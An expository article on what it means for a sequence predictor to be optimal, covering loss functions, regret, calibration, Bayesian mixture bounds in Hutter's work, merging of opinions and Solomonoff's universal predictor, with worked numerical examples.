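# Proofs that a sequence predictor is optimal, and what they assume

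## Sequence prediction and the meanings of "optimal"

Sequence prediction is the task of forecasting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. The symbols may stand for wet and dry days, coin tosses, price movements or the words of a text. Statisticians, information theorists and game theorists have worked on the task since the mid-twentieth century and have proved a number of predictors optimal or nearly optimal. "Optimal" has several meanings in these proofs, and a predictor that is optimal in one sense can be useless in another. Every proof also depends on assumptions, for example about what produces the sequence or how much computation the predictor may use.

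### The prediction game

The game runs in rounds. In round t, the predictor sees the symbols x₁ to xₜ₋₁ and assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next. Then xₜ appears, and the predictor incurs a loss that depends on its forecast and on xₜ. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines a predictor for this game as a rule that maps any finite string of zeros and ones to a probability distribution over the next bit. In some versions of the game, the predictor names a single symbol instead of assigning probabilities.

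Many theorems assume that a source generates the sequence. A source μ is a probability measure on infinite sequences. It gives each finite string x a probability μ(x), the probability that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and for binary sequences μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). After x, the conditional probability that the next symbol is 1 is μ(1 | x) = μ(x1)/μ(x). Multiplying these conditional probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string. A predictor's conditional probabilities also determine a probability for every string in this way, so theorists treat predictors and measures interchangeably. A source can be deterministic, in which case it puts probability 1 on a single sequence, such as the digits of π.

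The choice of loss matters. Logarithmic loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that came. It is about 0.693 for a forecast of 0.5, and infinite if the predictor gave the symbol probability zero. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the total logarithmic loss on a string is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole string. Li and Teng (2026) point out in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that developers of large language models minimise the same loss in training. Squared loss, for bits, is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of a 1 and y is the bit. 0-1 loss applies to single guesses and is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one.

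Logarithmic and squared loss are strictly proper, which means that only the true probability minimizes expected loss. Some losses are proper but not strictly so, and *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) notes that a wrong forecast can also minimize their expected value. 0-1 loss is an example. If the probability of rain is 0.7, forecasters who believe 0.51 and 0.7 both guess "rain" and have the same expected loss. A theorem about errors can therefore hold for a predictor whose probabilities are badly wrong.

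### What a wrong forecast costs

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and a predictor forecasts 0.5 on every toss, the expected losses per toss are as follows.

| Loss | Forecast 0.7 | Forecast 0.5 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (nats) | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| Squared | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0-1, guessing the likelier side, ties at random | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The excess of 0.082 nats is the relative entropy between the coin and the forecast, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a source μ and a forecast ρ over the symbols a, its definition is

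D(μ‖ρ) = Σₐ μ(a) ln( μ(a)/ρ(a) ),

which here comes to 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping μ and ρ changes it (to about 0.087 for this coin). The other part of the loss, 0.611 nats, is the coin's entropy, and no forecaster can avoid it.

Relative entropy suits sequences because it adds up across rounds. Li and Teng state this as the chain rule, under which the relative entropy between two distributions over whole strings equals the sum of the expected relative entropies between their next-symbol forecasts in each round. A bound on the relative entropy for whole strings therefore also bounds the total excess logarithmic loss. The same relative entropy, measured in nats, is an upper bound on the total expected squared difference between the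 forecast and the true probabilities. In the coin example, the forecast is off by 0.2 for heads and 0.2 for tails, so the squared differences sum to 0.08, close to the relative entropy of 0.082 nats.

A predictor that stays at 0.5 loses about 82 nats more than necessary in a thousand tosses and 823 in ten thousand, and the excess grows without limit. A predictor that learns, forecasting (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses, has a total excess of about 2.8 nats after a thousand tosses and about 4 after ten thousand. This total grows like half the logarithm of the number of tosses, so the excess per toss goes to zero. A Bayesian mixture (a weighted average) of a short list of candidate biases that includes 0.7 can keep the total below a constant.

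### Two benchmarks

In the coin example, the excess is measured against a predictor that knows the coin's bias. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (Hutter, 2003) builds its theorems on this comparison. Its informed predictor knows μ and in every round makes the forecast or guess with the lowest expected loss. No other predictor has a lower expected loss when μ generates the data, but the informed predictor's loss can still be large. On the coin, it averages 0.611 nats per toss, however long the sequence runs. The benchmark makes sense only if the data come from a source, and the comparison usually averages over the sequences that the source might have produced.

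The other benchmark assumes no source. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces it through a guessing game. In each of T rounds, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. If the numbers were independent draws from one distribution with variance σ², a player who knew the distribution would guess its mean every time and lose σ²T on average, so a player's excess loss over σ²T would be a sensible score. Orabona then drops the assumption of a distribution and measures the excess over the total loss of the single guess that would have done best on the sequence that actually occurred.

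Regret is the predictor's total loss minus the total loss of a stated benchmark on the same sequence. The usual benchmark is the best member of a fixed comparison set, chosen in hindsight. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all sequences of a given length. *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle* (2026) uses this measure for a set of fixed probability distributions. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the predictor's average loss per round is, in the long run, no higher than the benchmark's. Orabona traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. Savage disliked the name, which seems to have come from John Milnor, because it was "charged with emotion". James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games in 1957.

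The two benchmarks can differ widely. On the alternating sequence 010101…, an informed predictor that knows the rule loses nothing, while the best constant forecast, 0.5, loses 0.693 nats per symbol. A predictor with no regret against constant forecasts can therefore miss a pattern this simple. The best constant in hindsight is sometimes the harder benchmark. Suppose the 0.7 coin gives eight heads in ten tosses. The informed predictor, at 0.7, loses 5.26 nats in total, while the best constant in hindsight, 0.8, loses 5.00.

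Sterkenburg makes a related distinction between reliable and optimal predictors. A reliable predictor converges to the truth on every source in some class, so applying this guarantee requires assuming that the actual source in nature belongs to that class. An optimal predictor, in his usage, does about as well as any other method in some set, and the assumption is that this set includes the available methods. Someone who doubts that nature is computable may still accept that every usable prediction method is computable.

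### Kinds of optimality claim

Most writers use "optimal" more loosely than Sterkenburg does. The claims in the literature fall into roughly six kinds:

- A predictor converges if its probabilities approach the source's true probabilities as the sequence grows, except on a set of sequences with probability zero.
- It has bounded total excess loss if its expected total loss never exceeds the informed predictor's by more than a fixed amount.
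- It has the smallest worst-case regret if every other predictor has at least as much regret on its own worst sequence.
- It is Pareto optimal if no other predictor does at least as well on every hypothesis and better on at least one.
- It is calibrated if, among the occasions to which it gives probability p, the event happens in about a fraction p.
- It resists exploitation if no bettor from a stated class can win without limit against its odds while risking only a bounded sum.

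Convergence alone puts no limit on how long the predictor may go on being wrong. Hutter proves a stronger property for his predictors, which he calls convergence in mean sum. It means that the squared differences between the forecast and the true probability, added up over the whole infinite game, have a finite expected total c. The expected number of rounds in which the forecast is off by more than ε is therefore at most c/ε². If c = 3 and ε = 0.1, that bound is 300 rounds, though they may come at any time.

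Pareto optimality is a weak property, and Hutter treats it as a minimal demand. Suppose a predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.7, whatever it sees. If the hypotheses include a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, this predictor is Pareto optimal under logarithmic loss, because any different forecast would have a higher expected loss on that coin. It would also keep forecasting 0.7 through a million tosses of a coin that almost always lands tails.

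Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, measure calibration error by grouping the rounds by forecast. For each forecast value p, they take the gap between the number of times the event happened and the number that p implied, then add up the gaps. If it rains on 40 of the 100 days with a 30% forecast, those days contribute 10. The constant forecast 0.5 scores almost perfectly on 010101…, so calibration alone does not require the forecaster to find any pattern. But an adversary who knows each forecast in advance can make any forecaster's error grow by at least 0.5 every round, by choosing 1 whenever the forecast is at most 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Their game therefore allows the forecaster to randomise and requires the adversary to choose without seeing the current forecast. Under these rules, a forecaster can keep the expected error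 over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3), a classical bound due to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra. Dai and Fishelson lower the exponent to about 0.663.

### Computability and complexity

Several of the best-known results concern predictors that take every possible program into account, so stating them requires some terms from the theory of computation. A function is computable if some program, given any input, eventually halts with the right answer, or with an answer as precise as the user requests. A universal machine can imitate any other computer, given a description of that computer. A program in an ordinary programming language can do this too if memory is unlimited. For sequences, theorists prefer a monotone machine, which reads a stream of input, writes a stream of output and cannot erase any bit it has written.

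When such a machine reads fair coin flips as input, its output begins with a given string x with some probability. A program can approximate this probability by running the machine on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and adding the probability of each input that produces x. The total never decreases, and it converges to the true probability. But no general method can tell which of the inputs still running will eventually produce x, so there is no known bound on the remaining error. A number that can be approximated from below in this way is called lower semicomputable. A weaker notion is limit-computable, where the approximations converge but may move up as well as down. A conditional probability can behave like this because it is a ratio of two lower semicomputable numbers.

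A program may print a 1 and then, with probability one half, run forever without printing anything more. The string 1 then has probability 1, but the strings 10 and 11 together have probability only one half. A semimeasure allows this, because the probabilities of a string's one-symbol continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string itself. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) admits semimeasures so that general programs can count as predictors even if they stop producing output.

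Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed universal machine. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A typical record of a million fair coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. The complexity of a source is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Theorists normally count only self-delimiting programs, none of which is the beginning of another. The values 2^(−K) then add up to at most 1, so they can serve as prior weights that favour simple sources.

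K depends on the machine, but only up to an additive constant, roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. This constant is harmless when the two machines are fixed and the strings grow longer. For a single string, however, it can be any size if one can choose the machine after the string, as Sterkenburg stresses. K is also not computable. If a program could compute it, a short addition would let that program search through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a billion bits. The combined program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program of that length can print.

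### Why theorists of agents care

An agent that plans needs forecasts. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) describes a chain in which models support predictions, predictions support decisions, and decisions lead to actions. An earlier paper by Hutter gives an example of how a forecast affects a decision. Carrying an umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while wearing sunglasses gives a loss of 0 in sun and 1 in rain. The umbrella is the better choice when the chance of rain exceeds one in eight. If the true chance is 0.2 but the agent's predictor gives 0.1, the agent chooses the sunglasses, and its true expected loss is 0.20 instead of the umbrella's 0.14.

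Hutter calls a setting passive when the agent's actions do not affect the sequence, as when carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. In active settings the sequence depends on what the agent does. A doctor's treatment changes the patient's later condition, and a chess move changes the game. Much of the theory of agents nonetheless starts from results about passive prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for agents that learn among other agents, builds on Bayesian mixtures of this kind. If an agent can edit its own code, a guarantee for one fixed prediction rule covers the agent only until it changes that rule.

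## Bayesian mixtures when the true source is among the hypotheses

A forecaster who does not know the source of a sequence may have a list of candidates. A Bayesian mixture averages the candidates' forecasts and shifts weight towards those that have predicted well. If the true source is on the list, an assumption called realizability, a short proof shows that the mixture's total excess logarithmic loss stays below a fixed number, however long the sequence runs. Most other theorems about mixtures build on this bound.

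### The mixture and its weights

The list of candidates is the hypothesis class. It may be finite or countably infinite. Each source ν on the list gets a prior weight w(ν) greater than zero, and the weights add up to 1. The mixture ξ gives a string x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ_ν w(ν) ν(x).

This average is itself a probability measure, so the mixture's forecast that the symbol a comes after x is the ratio ξ(xa)/ξ(x). Hutter writes the same forecast as an average of the hypotheses' own forecasts, with weights that change from round to round:

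ξ(a | x) = Σ_ν w(ν | x) ν(a | x), where w(ν | xa) = w(ν | x) · ν(a | x) / ξ(a | x).

The update is Bayes' rule. A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the new symbol a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. For example, if the hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and all three start with equal weight, three tosses change the weights as follows.

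| Tosses so far | Weight of 0.3 | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.7 | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Heads | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.553 |
| Heads, heads | 0.108 | 0.301 | 0.590 | 0.596 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.188 | 0.373 | 0.439 | 0.550 |

### The central bound

Let μ be the true source and w its prior weight. The proof has five steps.

1. Every term in the sum that defines ξ(x) is at least zero, and one of the terms is w μ(x). So ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x) for every string x.
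2. Dividing and taking logarithms gives ln( μ(x)/ξ(x) ) ≤ ln(1/w) for every string x that μ can produce.
3. The average of the left-hand side over all strings of length n, with the probabilities that μ gives them, is the relative entropy Dₙ between μ and ξ. So Dₙ ≤ ln(1/w).
4. By the chain rule, Dₙ is also the sum, over rounds 1 to n, of the expected relative entropy dₜ between the true next-symbol probabilities and the mixture's forecast.
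5. Let sₜ be the squared difference between forecast and true probability in round t, summed over the possible symbols, and let Sₙ be the expected total of sₜ over n rounds. In every round sₜ ≤ dₜ, so Sₙ ≤ Dₙ ≤ ln(1/w).

The inequality in step 1, called dominance, means that the mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction w of the probability that the source gives it. Because w does not shrink as the string grows, the bound does not grow with n.

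Step 5 needs a separate argument, which is short when the symbols are bits. Let p be the true probability of a 1 and q the forecast, so that sₜ = 2(p − q)². With p fixed, the derivative of dₜ − sₜ with respect to q is (q − p)(1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). The second factor is never negative, because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. So dₜ − sₜ falls until q reaches p, where it is zero, and rises afterwards, which means it is never negative.

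The number ln(1/w) is small even for long lists of hypotheses. With equal weights, it is 1.10 nats for three hypotheses, 6.93 for 1,024 and 20.7 for a billion. Doubling the list adds 0.69 nats. For 1,024 hypotheses, it equals 10 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one of them.

For logarithmic loss, Dₙ equals the expected excess over the informed predictor, so the mixture of three coins has an expected excess of at most 1.10 nats if one of them is the source. Step 2 holds for each string separately, so on any sequence the mixture's total logarithmic loss is at most ln(1/w) above that of any hypothesis with weight w. For squared loss on bits, the expected excess in a round is (p − q)², which is half of sₜ, so the total expected excess is at most half of ln(1/w).

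The bound also limits how often the forecast can be far off. The three-coin mixture's forecast for heads is wrong by 0.1 or more in at most 55 rounds on average, because each such round adds at least 0.02 to a total whose expected value is at most 1.10.

Because the total stays finite, the difference between forecast and true probability goes to zero with probability 1. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, proves that their ratio, ξ/μ, also goes to 1, but only for the symbols that occur. He gives an example with two hypotheses, under which a 1 appears in round t with probability ½t⁻³ or ½t⁻². Suppose the first is true and the sequence consists only of zeros, which has positive probability. Both hypotheses predict the zeros well, so the weight of the false one does not go to zero. The mixture's probability for a 1 goes to zero, but its ratio to the true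 probability grows in proportion to t. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the mixture gives the right order of magnitude for the probability of a rare event that has not yet happened.

### From probabilities to guesses

A predictor that must guess a single symbol picks the one to which it assigns the highest probability, so a small error in probability can change the guess. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.501 and the mixture assigns it 0.499, a predictor using the true probability guesses 1, while one using the mixture guesses 0. The mixture's guess is wrong only slightly more often, with probability 0.501 instead of 0.499.

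Deterministic sources are the simplest case. Whenever the mixture predicts the wrong symbol, it had given the correct one a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the string so far falls by at least half. This probability starts at 1 and, by dominance, never falls below w. After k errors it is at most 2⁻ᵏ, so k is at most log₂(1/w). With 1,024 equally weighted sequences, the mixture makes at most 10 errors, however long the sequence. Because the weights are equal, it predicts by majority vote among the sequences that still fit the data, and each error eliminates at least half of them.

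For some lists of 1,024 sequences, no deterministic predictor can guarantee fewer than ten errors. Hutter considers a list in which each possible string of ten bits begins exactly one sequence. For any deterministic predictor, one of these sequences makes all of its first ten guesses wrong.

When the source is random, even the informed predictor makes errors. Let E be its expected number of errors in n rounds, and write S for Sₙ. Hutter's error bound is

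excess errors of the mixture ≤ S + √(4ES + S²), with S ≤ ln(1/w).

The proof starts with a single round. Let m be the informed predictor's guess and k the mixture's guess. If they agree, there is no excess error. If they differ, the mixture's chance of error is higher by Δ = μ(m) − μ(k), where both probabilities are conditional on the past. The mixture gave k at least as much probability as m, so the total squared difference between its forecasts and the true probabilities of these two symbols is smallest when both forecasts are halfway between μ(m) and μ(k). Each is then off by Δ/2, so sₜ ≥ Δ²/2, or Δ ≤ √(2sₜ).

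Let Q be the expected number of rounds in which the guesses differ. We sum the single-round result over all rounds and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products using the sums of squares. This shows that the total excess X is at most √(2QS). Hutter reaches the same expression by adding up a linear inequality and choosing its constants well. When two guesses differ, at least one is wrong, so Q is at most the sum of both predictors' expected errors. That sum is 2E + X, so X² ≤ 2(2E + X)S. Solving this quadratic inequality for X gives the bound.

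For a source with prior weight 1/1024, S is at most 6.93, and the bound has these values.

| Informed predictor's errors | Excess errors at most | Excess as a share of the informed predictor's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 174 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 534 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,272 | 0.5% |

The excess can grow without limit, but only like the square root of E, so the ratio of the two predictors' expected errors goes to 1. Since no predictor makes fewer expected errors than the informed one, the mixture's expected errors exceed those of any other predictor by at most this same excess, even if that predictor was designed for the true source.

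The excess is much smaller if the source is never close to a fair coin. Hutter shows that if the true probability of a 1 always differs from one half by at least ε, the total excess is finite, at most ln(1/w)/ε². The single-round argument lowers this bound to ln(1/w)/ε, because when the guesses differ, the forecast and the true probability lie on opposite sides of one half, and the ratio of excess error to squared difference is at most 1/ε. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 and has prior weight 1/1024, the lower bound allows at most about 35 excess errors in an infinite game. The general bound already allows 174 by the time the informed predictor has made 1,000 errors.

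### Other losses

Forecasts usually serve decisions whose costs are uneven. For any loss between 0 and 1, let the mixture predictor choose the action with the lowest expected loss under ξ, and let L be the informed predictor's expected total loss. Hutter bounds the excess by

Dₙ + √(4LDₙ + Dₙ²) ≤ 2Dₙ + 2√(LDₙ), with Dₙ ≤ ln(1/w).

If L is 1,000 and w is 1/1024, the left-hand side is again about 174 and the right-hand side about 180. To prove the right-hand form, Hutter first shows that in each round, for any positive number A, the mixture's expected loss is at most (1 + A) times the informed predictor's loss plus (2 + 1/A) times the relative entropy dₜ. He proves this for two symbols by calculus, then reduces larger alphabets to that case. Summing over the rounds gives an excess loss of at most AL + Dₙ/A + 2Dₙ, and this bound is smallest at A = √(Dₙ/L). The proof of the tighter left-hand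 form is much longer and relies partly on numerical or graphical analysis.

Relative entropy has replaced squared difference here, and Hutter shows with an example that the change is necessary. Suppose that a missed alarm has a loss of 1, a false alarm has a loss of 0.1, and correct decisions have no loss. The true source never produces the event, while a rival hypothesis with the same weight gives it probability 0.2 in the first round. The mixture therefore gives the event probability 0.1. The expected loss is 0.09 for sounding the alarm and 0.1 for staying silent, so the mixture predictor sounds the alarm and incurs a loss of 0.1. The squared difference is 0.02, so a bound with S in place of D would limit the loss to 0.04.

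Hutter (2001) notes in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* that the loss function may change over time and depend on everything seen so far, because the proof never compares losses across rounds. A loss bounded by other limits can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

An older bound by Neri Merhav and Meir Feder limits the excess to √(2nDₙ), where n is the number of rounds. It can be slightly better than Hutter's bound when the informed predictor loses a lot in every round, but it is far worse when the informed predictor loses little. If the informed predictor has lost 1,000 in total after a million rounds, the older bound allows an excess of about 3,700, compared with 174 under Hutter's.

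Hutter also applies the loss bound to a betting game. A dealer has one die with two black and four white faces and another with four black and two white. Each round, the dealer picks a die by a fixed rule that the player doesn't know, such as one based on the digits of π. A $3 bet on the colour rolled returns $5 if correct. Someone who knew the rule would win two bets in three and make 33 cents per round on average. If the rule has prior weight 1/1024 in the player's mixture, the bound implies that the player's expected total profit is positive after at most about 2,290 rounds. This number is large because the average gain is small compared with the $5 difference between winning and losing a bet.

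### How far the error bound can be improved

Hutter shows that the error formula is exact for some hypothesis classes. His construction uses 2ⁿ sources, one for each string of n bits. Under the source for the string a, each bit of the sequence matches the corresponding bit of a with probability ½(1 + ε), independently of the others. The informed predictor is given a and guesses its bits. The mixture with equal weights always assigns probability ½ to both values of the next bit, because past bits carry no information about later bits of a. It may break these ties by always guessing 0. If a is all ones, every guess is then the less likely bit.

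With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, each bit matches with probability 0.55. The informed predictor makes 450 errors on average and the mixture makes 550. The squared difference is 0.005 per round, so S = 5. The bound on the mixture's excess errors is 5 + √(4 · 450 · 5 + 25) = 5 + 95 = 100, which equals its actual average excess.

Hutter covers predictors that vary their guesses with the data by averaging over all the sources. If *a* is chosen at random, each bit is a fair coin toss whatever came before, so every predictor makes 500 errors on average. For any predictor, at least one source therefore causes 500 errors or more, an excess of at least 50. That is half of what the bound allows, and Hutter left open whether the factor of two can be removed.

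The example shows that the formula is tight in terms of S, but it doesn't show that S can be close to ln(1/w). With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally weighted sources, ln(1/w) is 693, and substituting this for S would give a useless bound of about 2,000 errors in 1,000 rounds. Another construction by Hutter has only two sources, whose probabilities for a 1 lie on either side of one half and slowly approach it. If the true source has a much smaller prior weight than the other, the excess grows roughly like √(E ln(1/w)) divided by ln n. A low prior weight can therefore raise the excess almost to the limit set by the general bound.

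### Pareto optimality

The bounds compare the mixture predictor with one that knows the source. Hutter also shows that the mixture predictor is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other predictor without this knowledge has an expected total loss that is no higher under every hypothesis and lower under at least one. If such a predictor existed, the sum of its expected losses, weighted by the prior, would be lower than the mixture predictor's, because all the weights are positive. But this sum is the expected loss on sequences drawn from the mixture ξ, which the mixture predictor chooses its actions to minimize.

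Similar arguments work for the squared difference and the relative entropy, but not for some other measures of accuracy, such as the sum of absolute differences between forecast and true probabilities.

The same weighted sum limits how much a predictor can gain by specialising. If a rival does worse than the mixture under only one hypothesis, by an amount Δ, its gain under any other hypothesis is at most Δ times the ratio of the first hypothesis's prior weight to the other's. For example, if it incurs one extra unit of loss under a hypothesis with weight 1/2, it can reduce its loss by at most 512 units under a hypothesis with weight 1/1024. If the extra unit is instead under the hypothesis with weight 1/1024, the reduction under the one with weight 1/2 is at most 1/512 of a unit.

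The theorem is weak because its proof works for any positive weights. Suppose that the hypotheses are two coins with heads probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and that the 0.3 coin, which is the true source, has prior weight 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Each toss multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.4 in a typical run, so its weight takes roughly 680 tosses to match the other coin's. For most of that time the forecast stays close to 0.7. This mixture is Pareto optimal, just like the one with equal weights, whose forecast gets close to 0.3 within a few dozen tosses. The weights therefore have to be chosen on other grounds, and Hutter proposes giving more weight to sources with short programs. For agents whose actions change the sequence, Pareto optimality can rule out even less.

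### Merging of opinions

The bounds so far concern the next symbol. A forecaster may also care about events far in the future, or events that depend on the entire future, such as whether a pattern will ever break. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that forecasts of such events also converge.

Their theorem measures disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It requires the source to be absolutely continuous with respect to the forecaster's distribution, meaning that any event the forecaster gives probability zero also has probability zero under the source. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents the theorem as a result about two people with different prior beliefs who watch the same data forever. If they consider the same events impossible, both can be sure that their forecasts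 of the entire future will converge.

Dominance implies absolute continuity, because if ξ ≥ wμ, any event with probability zero under the mixture ξ also has probability zero under the source μ. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* states the theorem in terms of absolute continuity, and its convergence result for agents that model one another depends on it.

With dominance, the theorem follows from the central bound. The relative entropy for the whole infinite sequence is a sum over rounds and is at most ln(1/w). The expected relative entropy for everything after round t is the sum of the terms after t, which goes to zero as t grows because the full sum is finite. Total variation distance is at most the square root of half the relative entropy, so it also goes to zero on average. The relative entropy for the remaining future never rises on average from one round to the next. By a standard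 theorem of probability, a non-negative quantity with this property converges with probability 1, and here the limit is zero because the average goes to zero.

For example, suppose that a mixture gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one under which every symbol is a 1 and another under which each symbol is independently a 1 with probability 0.99. After 500 ones, the weight of the first hypothesis is about 0.993. Under the second, a 0 is certain to appear eventually. The mixture therefore gives a probability of about 0.993 that all of the infinitely many remaining symbols will be 1s.

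### Continuous families of sources

A coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1. A mixture over all these biases uses a density instead of individual weights, and an integral instead of a sum. Each single bias then has weight zero, so ln(1/w) is infinite and the proof above fails at its first step.

The remedy is to keep a small neighbourhood of the true bias instead of a single term. Biases within about 1/√n of each other cannot be distinguished after n tosses, so all the sources in a neighbourhood of that width explain the data nearly as well as the true one. The neighbourhood's weight is the prior density times a multiple of 1/√n, so its contribution to the bound grows like ½ ln n. For a family with d parameters, the growth is (d/2) ln n.

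For independent draws from the same distribution, Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron worked out the remaining terms in 1990. Hutter sketches an extension of their proof to other sources, including finite-state Markov processes, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. His bound is

Dₙ ≤ ln(1/w(θ)) + (d/2) ln(n/2π) + ½ ln det J + o(1),

where w(θ) is the prior density at the true parameter θ. J is the average Fisher information per symbol, which measures how sharply the data distinguish θ from nearby values, and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. The family must be smooth, the prior density must be continuous and positive at θ, and θ must not lie on the edge of the permitted range.

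Under extra technical conditions, Clarke and Barron also give an exact version for independent draws, with 2πe in place of 2π. For a coin with bias 0.7 and a uniform prior, it matches the excess of the rule that forecasts (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses, because that rule is the mixture with a uniform prior. A mixture over a finite list of 1,024 biases that includes 0.7 has an excess of at most 6.93 nats over any number of tosses. The mixture with the uniform prior exceeds 6.93 nats only after about 3.8 million tosses, so its guarantee is better for any shorter run.

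With a uniform prior, the bound still depends on the true parameter through the Fisher information. Jorma Rissanen showed in 1996 that a prior density proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information makes the bound the same for every parameter value in the interior of the parameter space. For a single parameter, this prior is known as Jeffreys' prior.

Merging can fail for such a mixture even though its excess loss per symbol goes to zero. If a source produces only ones, the rule (h + 1)/(n + 2) gives another 1 probability 501/502 after 500 of them, and this probability goes to 1 as more ones appear. Its forecasts for the next hundred symbols also become accurate. But the uniform prior gives no weight to a bias of exactly 1, so the rule always assigns probability zero to an endless run of ones, which the source is certain to produce.

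### The premises of the proofs

None of these proofs requires the symbols to be independent. The general ones for countable lists also don't require the source to be stationary, which would mean that its statistics stay the same over time. The source may follow one rule on weekdays and another at weekends, or change permanently after a million symbols, as long as a hypothesis in the list describes the whole pattern of change. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* relies on not having to assume stationarity, because the other learners in an agent's environment keep changing their behaviour.

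Hutter names three assumptions behind his loss bounds: the source is in the class, the loss is bounded, and decisions do not influence the sequence. The proof uses the first assumption, realizability, at its first step, where the sum for ξ(x) contains the term wμ(x) and so ξ(x) ≥ wμ(x). The rest of the proof depends on this inequality, called dominance. If the source is not in the class, the term is missing, although a hypothesis sufficiently close to the source can sometimes take its place. A countable mixture must also give the source a positive prior weight, because the update only multiplies weights and a hypothesis that starts with zero weight keeps it whatever the data.

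The loss must be bounded because the loss from a single decision could otherwise exceed any total the theorem allows. Logarithmic loss is unbounded but does not need this condition, since its expected excess is the relative entropy itself.

The comparison with the informed predictor assumes passive prediction, meaning that decisions don't change the sequence. Both predictors therefore see the same history and face the same probabilities for what comes next. If decisions did change the sequence, the two would soon face different histories, and the informed predictor could gain by accepting a higher loss now to reduce its later losses. Choosing the action with the lowest immediate loss would then no longer be optimal, even for a predictor that knew the source.

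The proofs also ignore how much computation a forecast takes, since their bounds count only errors and losses. A mixture over 1,024 hypotheses has to obtain 1,024 forecasts and update 1,024 weights in every round. If the list of hypotheses is infinite, the forecast is an infinite sum, and a program may be able to approximate it but not to bound the remaining error.

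## Solomonoff's predictor for every computable source

The ln(1/w) bound for a Bayesian mixture holds for any countable list of hypotheses that includes the source. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor, usually written M, whose list covers every computable source. If some program can compute the source's probabilities, M's expected total error is finite, with a bound proportional to the length of the shortest such program.

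### Two ways to build M

In the first construction, M(x) is the probability that a universal monotone machine's output begins with x when its input is fair coin flips. Hutter writes it as

M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits and the sum covers the minimal programs for x. A program is minimal if the machine's output begins with x, but not if the program's last bit is missing. Since coin flips produce any particular 20-bit program with probability 2⁻²⁰, strings with short programs get high probabilities.

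Suppose a 20-bit program prints ones forever, and a 10-bit program makes the machine copy the rest of its input. Copying produces n ones only if the next n coin flips are all ones, so it contributes 2^(−10−n) to the probability of that string. The 20-bit program contributes 2⁻²⁰ however large n is. The two contributions are equal after ten ones. After twenty, the 20-bit program contributes 1,024 times as much as copying, and a predictor with only these two programs would give another 1 a probability of about 0.9995.

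The other construction is a Bayesian mixture,

ξ(x) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν. This class contains every computable source, along with hypotheses whose output may stop. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, note that Solomonoff himself averaged ordinary probability measures. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, later admitted semimeasures so that a program could approximate the mixture from below. No program can list exactly the computable measures, but one can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, with repetitions.

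The two constructions agree up to a constant factor, for two reasons.

1. Every lower semicomputable semimeasure describes the output of some monotone machine that reads coin flips. The mixture ξ is one of these semimeasures, so some machine produces it. The universal machine imitates that machine after reading a fixed string of c bits, which coin flips supply with probability 2^(−c). So M(x) ≥ 2^(−c) ξ(x) for every x.
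2. M is also a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is one of the hypotheses in the mixture. So ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(M)) M(x) for every x.

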